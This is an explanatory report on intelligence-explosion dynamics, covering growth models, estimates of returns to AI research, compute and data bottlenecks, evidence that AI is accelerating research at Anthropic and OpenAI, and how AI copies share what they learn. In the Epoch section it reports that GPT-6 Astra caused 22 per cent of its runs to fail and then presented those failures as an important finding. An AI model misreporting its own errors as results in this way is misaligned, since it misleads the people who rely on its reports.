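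The model also treats λ and β as constants, which is doubtful when the workforce grows enormously. With a constant λ, adding researchers helps no matter how many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter for limits on how much research can happen in parallel. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The constants could also change in ways that speed up AI research. For instance, if copies that share their findings duplicate less work, λ would rise.

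### More labour or more intelligence

In the equation L = C·A, better software increases the number of AI workers but doesn't make any of them smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes the standard model as an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. Ord thinks this model gives something of a lower bound on what might happen. An AI that can multiply its workforce can also work on increasing its own intelligence, and the best strategy presumably combines the two. Researchers still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

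It also makes the intelligence explosion and knowledge sharing across copies look more alike. The standard mathematics of recursive self-improvement already describes a growing population of copies, although it has no term for what those copies learn while working.

Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity of labour. If only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and instead models research as a range of tasks that all contribute and can't easily replace one another. In this model, AI progress has two separate effects. It raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

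Neither effect can cause an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for its own tasks, but the tasks people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Each effect has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks done by people shrinks fast enough.

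Chan and colleagues show how smarter AI might fit into the standard equation. If A measures training efficiency, a higher A gives the developer a more capable model for the same computing power, rather than more copies of an equally capable one. The mathematics stays the same if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, because if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a gain in capability may be worth more than the same proportional gain in numbers.

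A model of intelligence itself would also need a scale, and the choice of scale affects how progress looks. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. This weakens the chess evidence for diminishing returns, because the same results look linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds.

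Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. As Ord notes, if A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity while other abilities lag far behind. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the model was perfectly reliable at that kind of task, however long. The model could still lack creativity or continual learning.

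### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a developer has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes ten steps a second well enough, but the steps in AI development can last for months or years.

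Suppose each round of improvement turns A into A + A². Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, then 42, then 1,806. The fifth round takes it past three million, and after ten rounds it has more than 200 digits. But A is always finite if every round takes the same time, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A goes to infinity in the time that the first round would take.

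For the curve to become vertical, the rounds have to get shorter. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many steps.
2. The gains add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

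Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the second fails, A stays below some limit however many rounds there are. The conditions are also sufficient, because if both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time and take A past every finite level.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose the researchers who make computers faster are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year 4. Ord calls this an instructive toy model, because it leaves out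 the diminishing returns and slow factories that hold back real chip-making.

The rounds must also get shorter fast enough for their total time to be finite. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times approach zero, but their total grows without limit. More than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but A would never become infinite, however much it grew in each one. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on are enough for a singularity. Both conditions must be met, however far either one is exceeded.

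This difference is hard to see in doubling time, the more familiar measure. In the A + A² example, the average doubling time falls towards zero because each round takes the same time but contains more doublings than the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit with a continuous model in which each gain takes time to feed back into research. Its reproduction number, which works much like Yudkowsky's k, measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, more computing power and researchers make gains multiply faster, but only up to a maximum set by the length of the development cycle. If the number is 1.5 and the cycle takes three months, the effect of a gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year.

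The theorem still allows very fast growth. With three-month rounds, the A + A² rule would increase capability more than three million times in fifteen months. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote, as the default form of explosive growth in models with rounds. Fixed-length rounds would at least give people time to examine each new system before it built the next, but the jump from one system to the next would keep getting larger.

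### Ceilings and phases

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equations are meant to fit only part of the process. A minimum generation time or a ceiling on capability could end the period in which they apply.

Some improvement loops are already very short. An AI might redesign its harness in seconds, but a fixed model that keeps doing so will probably soon run out of useful changes. Larger gains depend on slower work. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI may shorten these loops a great deal, but each probably has a minimum length.

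A minimum doubling time would eventually make the growth in Solomonoff's example ordinary exponential growth. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings keep to the original schedule and take three years and nine months in total. After that, computer speed still grows extremely fast, doubling every three months, or increasing sixteenfold every year.

If each round also improves A by a constant proportion, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expects an explosion to go through these phases:

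- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Neural networks might make poor use of computing power compared with some undiscovered design. Training data could also lack information, particularly knowledge that depends on context or that people can't easily put into words. Copies that learned on the job might supply some of it.

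Parts of the process can reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training depends on two algorithms that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power that algorithm needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other algorithm. In Burtsev's model, too, a loop stops amplifying gains as it nears the limit of its research approach, although a major scientific advance could raise that limit.

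An explosion with limits could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken a decade. Ord thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

### What early measurements can show

Anyone preparing for an intelligence explosion would want to know which curve AI was on before the curves moved far apart. In the example at the start of this section, A after six months is 1.56 if p is 0.5, 1.65 if p is 1, and 1.78 if p is 1.5. Measurements of AI capability are rough enough to miss differences this small.

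More precise measurements would help if p were constant, but it may not be. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole path, so faster growth later can make up for slow growth now, and a bottleneck can end a period of acceleration. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months, which eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every t. In the standard equation, however, rising growth rates like these mean that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

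Burtsev points out that fast progress is also poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company can speed up its research by buying more computers and hiring more people without strengthening the feedback. When a loop first becomes self-amplifying, its effects may be too small to distinguish from ordinary progress.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider whether the exponent is rising, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. Developers could probably report these more easily than they could measure intelligence, since they know when they started and finished training each model.

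## Evidence on how far AI can speed up AI research

If AI did all the research on AI software, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research, r, were above 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of software, but most of their ranges include values on both sides of 1. Since mid-2026, AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI already does. Those figures, together with an outside assessment of one company, are good evidence that AI is already helping to improve AI and has sped up progress, but weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating.

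### Estimates of r

Anyone estimating r needs two records: how much a kind of software improved, and how much research went into it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of Epoch AI, compiled such records for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program, and gave an r of 0.825. At that value, doubling all the research so far on Stockfish would make it about 1.8 times as efficient. For the other four, they gave ranges that they thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value:

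| Kind of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. *GATE* summarizes these results as an r of about 1.25 and bases its default value on that figure. This is a fair middle figure, but it doesn't show how wide the ranges are, and none of the five programs is a language model.

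The measure of research effort is the weakest part. Nobody records research effort directly, so economists use stand-ins such as spending or the number of researchers. When Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested this approach on productivity across the economy, they found very little statistical evidence that their measure of research affected productivity. They also found that dividing one growth rate by the other, as Cunningham and colleagues do for AI, probably overestimates r substantially for chess. The estimate for AI could be too high for the same reason.

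Forethought has tried to estimate r for AI software as a whole. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from the growth of research effort and the pace of software improvement, then adjusted for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They gave progress about a 60 per cent chance of accelerating after AI took over the research.

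Values in that range imply very different futures. Suppose β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.32, as in GATE. Once software was a thousand times more efficient, its percentage growth rate would be about a quarter of its starting value if r were 0.4, about 1.5 times that value if r were 1.2, and about 300 times if r were 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden also expect an initial jump in the speed of software progress, whatever r is. They estimate that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. If r were below 1, progress would then slow, but it could stay well above the old pace for a long time.

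A more recent Forethought paper, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), gives a reason to lower the estimate. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models. The paper suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. Halving the median of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold. The median already includes an adjustment for limited computing power, so this calculation may count part of the effect twice. Still, Forethought accepts that the problem "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone.

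### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its supply of chips stayed the same, most of the new workers might have to wait to run their experiments. Tadepalli deliberately leaves this problem out of his model and looks only at when AI labour can replace human labour.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can use more research labour in place of computing power. If σ is well above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding labour alone doesn't help, just as a haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from hiring an eleventh driver.

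Using their main model, Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could go ahead without more chips. Their second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, gave a σ of about 0, meaning that extra researchers would achieve little without a matching increase in computing power. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what kind of experiment drives progress. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and on how much computing power companies use for research, and they plan to run randomized trials to get a better estimate.

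Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they need runs as large as the company's biggest, a more efficient algorithm gives them a better model from each run but no more runs. Smarter researchers could still choose their experiments better, which a σ of 0 rules out, so the true value of σ is probably somewhat higher than in the second model.

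Companies seem to have more experiments waiting than they can run. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to Astra in one major kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

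### Training data

Language models have improved partly because developers trained them on more and more data, and human writing is running short. Forethought accepts that this shortage will slow an intelligence explosion but argues that it won't stop progress from accelerating.

The amount of data is the smallest problem in this account. Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate the past trend of AI systems needing less computing power and less data to reach the same ability. Experiments also don't use data up, so researchers can run a thousand of them on the same dataset.

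The quality of data is harder to improve. Developers currently do it by discarding poor text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building practice tasks from software that people have already written. These methods all rely on human skill, so once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any it has seen. It might do so by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. It could also set itself hard problems and check its answers, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Both methods need computing power, which is scarce.

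New techniques create another problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Adding the AI's own paper to the training data wouldn't help much, because current models need many varied examples to learn something well. An AI that matched human researchers on today's techniques could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write millions of examples for its successor, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from text written by people.

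Forethought's central argument is that data scarcity slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months with plenty of data. If scarcity makes each one take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

The argument fails if data scarcity slows each advance more than the last. If scarcity multiplied the time for the first advance by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by almost 3.4, the advances would take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought has some reason to expect the effect to shrink instead, because better training methods should eventually let AI learn a new technique from a few examples. Developers in many fields already use data close to the best human quality. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Forethought thinks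 plausible, the effect is probably small. Overall, Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

This conclusion covers only what happens after AI has matched human researchers. Forethought thinks data could significantly delay that point, because developers have plenty of examples of code but few of good judgement about what to research. (It expects AI to learn most other jobs later, from data gathered in real workplaces.)

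### Friction in large projects

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his site Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI. But he expects growing complexity to offset much of the gain, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's first reason is that AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error rate on test data. A model with a lower error rate isn't always more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. He says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, which tried to automate the design of neural networks, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

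Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves). A researcher who directs three or four agents gets a lot more done, but few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Putting an AI in charge would remove this human limit, but copies of one model tend to suggest similar solutions. In Jones's model, this duplication would mean a lower λ and therefore a lower r.

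The last source of friction is money. A leading company spends billions of dollars on computing power, and its managers argue over who gets it. Lambert doubts they would hand all of it to AI, although he thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that great new ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. It says its Claude models now do this work well. Anthropic adds that research judgement may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns, as happened with explaining jokes. This second point is weaker than the first, because learning to explain jokes is little evidence that AI will learn research judgement.

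In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that bears on Lambert's point about parallel agents. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed their own experiments and shared their findings with each other. A solution scored 0 per cent if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

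So parallel copies don't necessarily hinder each other. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a single number to improve, and Lambert expects AI to do well on that kind of task. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to the full-size models Anthropic offers to the public.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole project can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

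### More code and more experiments

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

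Even eight times as much good code wouldn't make research eight times faster, because writing code is only part of the job. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because Anthropic wouldn't have had someone spend four years on them.

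Anthropic also surveyed 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are often bad at judging how much AI increases their output, and METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

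Trials avoid that problem but have others. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20 per cent slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a later trial couldn't settle whether this had changed. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. AI probably helped those programmers most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

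Fixed tasks make it easier to compare models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

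METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar test involving people. METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared two models rather than comparing work with and without AI.

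OpenAI's figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

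Those numbers measure effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. That measure is closer to research progress, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

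From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to try to measure the pace of progress directly, with access to internal data and about fifteen members of staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying that it could help other AI developers.

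The public part of the case uses an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests also have clear answers, so the same speed-up might not apply to messier work.

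METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's detailed reasons. METR also found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so in the loop it describes, AI makes people work much faster.

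Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Progress in capability comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
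2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could do alone.

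Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well. But the second step assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. If the two were needed in fixed proportions, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace. METR's result is therefore some evidence against strictly fixed proportions, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew faster than before.

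Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding too. The finding counts against Lambert's prediction for the near future. But METR can't calculate r from a doubled pace alone, because it would also need to know how much research labour had increased. Cotra inferred the tenfold figure from the speed-up, so using it to explain the speed-up would be circular.

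### Research judgement

How much further the loop can go without people depends partly on whether AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It judged the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

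This test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64 per cent figure.

OpenAI's records also show that people still do most of the steering. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

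Epoch AI tested six models on whole pieces of work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, running small experiments and writing short articles. It graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the best two models each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of that work or sent it back. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

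The second round, in November 2026, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models reached the employee standard. Two of them lead Epoch's index of test scores, so a high test score doesn't yet mean that a model can do this work unaided.

Epoch's staff study AI and don't train leading models, so their tasks are only a rough guide to work at Anthropic or OpenAI. AI output that fails a task can still save time if a person can fix it quickly, so AI could double the pace of progress at Anthropic while still failing Epoch's test. The test may also become outdated soon. Before publishing the first round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that job.

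## How copies of an AI share what they learn

In the example of a thousand copies, the developer combines each day's lessons overnight. It could do this by having the copies exchange notes or pieces of code, by training a new version on records of their work, or by combining their weights directly. These methods differ in cost and in how much of each lesson they lose. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude retain information about their users by storing notes, but the coding tool Cursor has updated a model's weights from its users' sessions several times a day.

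### Notes and code

The simplest method is for each copy to write what it learned in a shared store when it finishes a task, which doesn't change the model's weights. Another copy can later search the store for entries that match its own task, and its software adds them to its input. For example, a copy that handles billing might note that one insurer rejects a certain code unless the claim includes a referral number. Every other copy can use that note within seconds, and so can copies of a different model, because they only have to read it.

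Storing notes is cheap, but a copy has to read the relevant ones again for every task. Notes also leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, tested this with an agent that answered questions about a company's internal rules and could look up documents only 100 times. When it saved only the facts it needed for the current question, it had to fetch the same documents again and soon ran out of lookups. When it saved whole documents, its lookups lasted longer and it could keep answering new questions. Whole documents make the input longer, though, and the computing cost of reading an input generally rises with the square of its length, so an input ten times as long costs about a hundred times as much. (The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes storage devices, but the result is hardly surprising.)

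Notes can also contradict each other. If a landlord accepts a clause six times and refuses it four times, a leasing copy that reads only one of those ten notes may draw the wrong lesson. Yamanaka and colleagues tested agents on three options that gave rewards at random. An agent that repeated its last success and switched after a failure earned much less than one that tracked each option's average reward. A large shared store therefore needs a way to combine its entries as well as find them.

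A copy can also store what it learns as a program. In 2023, the AI agent Voyager wrote reusable skills for the video game *Minecraft* as code and saved them in a library. Code records a procedure exactly, so another copy can run it without working out the steps again. But a program doesn't include the judgement about when to use it, and it may stop working when a website or file format it relies on changes.

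### Experiments with pooled memory

Yamanaka and colleagues also tested whether agents learn faster when they share. Ten agents each answered 50 questions in a different order, and pooled their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. The agent that went last in each round, which could use everything the other nine had stored, reached a success rate of 62 per cent. An agent working alone needed 500 attempts to reach the same rate.

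Sharing let each agent reach the same level after a tenth as many attempts of its own, but it didn't help the agents learn more from each attempt, since the total amount of experience was the same in both cases. The test also favoured sharing, because the ten agents appear to have worked on the same 50 questions. An agent could often find another's successful attempt at the question it was trying to answer.

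Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, studied something closer to an office where each employee has a personal copy of the same agent. They separated lessons about how to do a task, which may help everyone, from preferences, which belong to one user. A procedure for writing code may be useful to the whole company, for example, while one programmer's way of naming files isn't. They tested four language models on three sets of tasks. These are the average scores across the four models, out of 100:

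| What the agent could draw on | Using websites | Booking and ordering for a user | Coding over many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| The user's preferences | not tested | 22.0 | 64.6 |
| The user's preferences and past tasks | 43.3 | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| The same, plus lessons from other users | 46.5 | 24.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | not tested | 22.8 | 64.4 |

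(The website tasks involved no preferences, so there the agents drew only on past tasks.)

Lessons from other users raised every model's average score on every set of tasks, but only by one to three points overall. Giving a model the user's own preferences helped far more. Adding other people's preferences lowered the average scores, which suggests that a fleet of AI copies has to be selective about what it shares.

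The website test also excluded the user's own experience of the site being tested, so it measured sharing where an agent's own history was least useful. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helps most when an agent has little relevant experience of its own. In the fleet, a copy would gain a lot from the store on its first billing job but might gain very little after a year of billing work.

Other recent experiments support the same conclusion. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a system in which different kinds of agents reuse each other's written experience. These agents did better than agents using several existing memory systems, and they succeeded more often as they repeated tasks. The system removes task details before sharing experience, but it does not formally guarantee privacy. *MemCo* (2026) cautions that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment and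 the decision it faces.

### The saxophone problem

Some skills are hard to write down. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone through notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However carefully the teacher improves the notes, no student will play well on the first try. Patel returns to the example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he argues that the experience has to accumulate in the brain at some point. He expects the same of many skills that AI would need at work.

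The example fits skills that people learn through many small corrections, such as playing an instrument. Patel thinks editing is similar, because his editors became very good by noticing small things about what excites him and his audience, and he never turned those things into formal exercises. The example is much less convincing for facts and rules, since a note about the insurer's referral number loses almost nothing. Patel also accepts that written summaries work better for software than for most jobs, because so much of software work is text.

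A language model is also better prepared than the student, because it has trained on an enormous amount of human work before it reads any notes. In Patel's essay-writing sessions, the correction that helped the model was a paragraph he rewrote, and saving that paragraph might keep more of the lesson than summarizing it. That could work for one essay, but a year of corrections might be too much for the model to reread before every task.

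### Hinton's argument about bandwidth

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that identical copies of a network can share what they learn by exchanging changes to their weights instead of using language. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he explains that thousands of copies can each train on a different dataset and then average their changes. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

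In an interview excerpt published by CEOInterviews as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits when they average their weights. If speech carries about 40 bits a second, a person would have to talk without stopping for about 800 years to convey that much. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton puts the advantage at "millions of times".

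Developers already use this method, called data-parallel training, to build large models. Many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same weights and process a different batch of examples. Each group calculates how it would change every weight, and then all the groups apply the average change. This keeps the copies identical after every step, so training produces a single model that has learned from all the examples.

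The comparison with speech overstates how much more useful knowledge AI copies can share than people can. Learning one small fact may slightly change a huge number of weights, so an exchange of a trillion bits doesn't contain a trillion bits of new lessons. People also learn from writing. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) notes that a human Go player can draw on more than a lifetime of play by studying what earlier generations wrote down. A footnote to Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that AIs may even want to keep communicating in words or other symbols, because doing so forces them to compress information into insights.

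Hinton's argument is strongest for skills like playing the saxophone, which are learned through many small adjustments. But it also assumes that the copies are identical when they combine their changes, and copies that have spent a day learning different jobs no longer are.

### Federated averaging

Exchanging changes after every step is practical inside a data centre, but it takes a lot of communication when the copies are far apart. If each weight takes two bytes, a model with a trillion weights has to send two terabytes every time. *Federated averaging*, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced, reduces the number of exchanges by letting each copy take many steps on its own. Each round has four steps:

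1. A central computer sends every copy the same weights.
2. Each copy trains on its own examples.
3. The copies send back their new weights but keep their examples.
4. The central computer averages the weights, giving more influence to copies that trained on more examples.

Suppose one of the shared weights is 1.0. Copy A trains on 300 examples and moves it to 1.2, while copy B trains on 100 examples and moves it to 0.8. The new shared weight is:

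(300 × 1.2 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = 1.1

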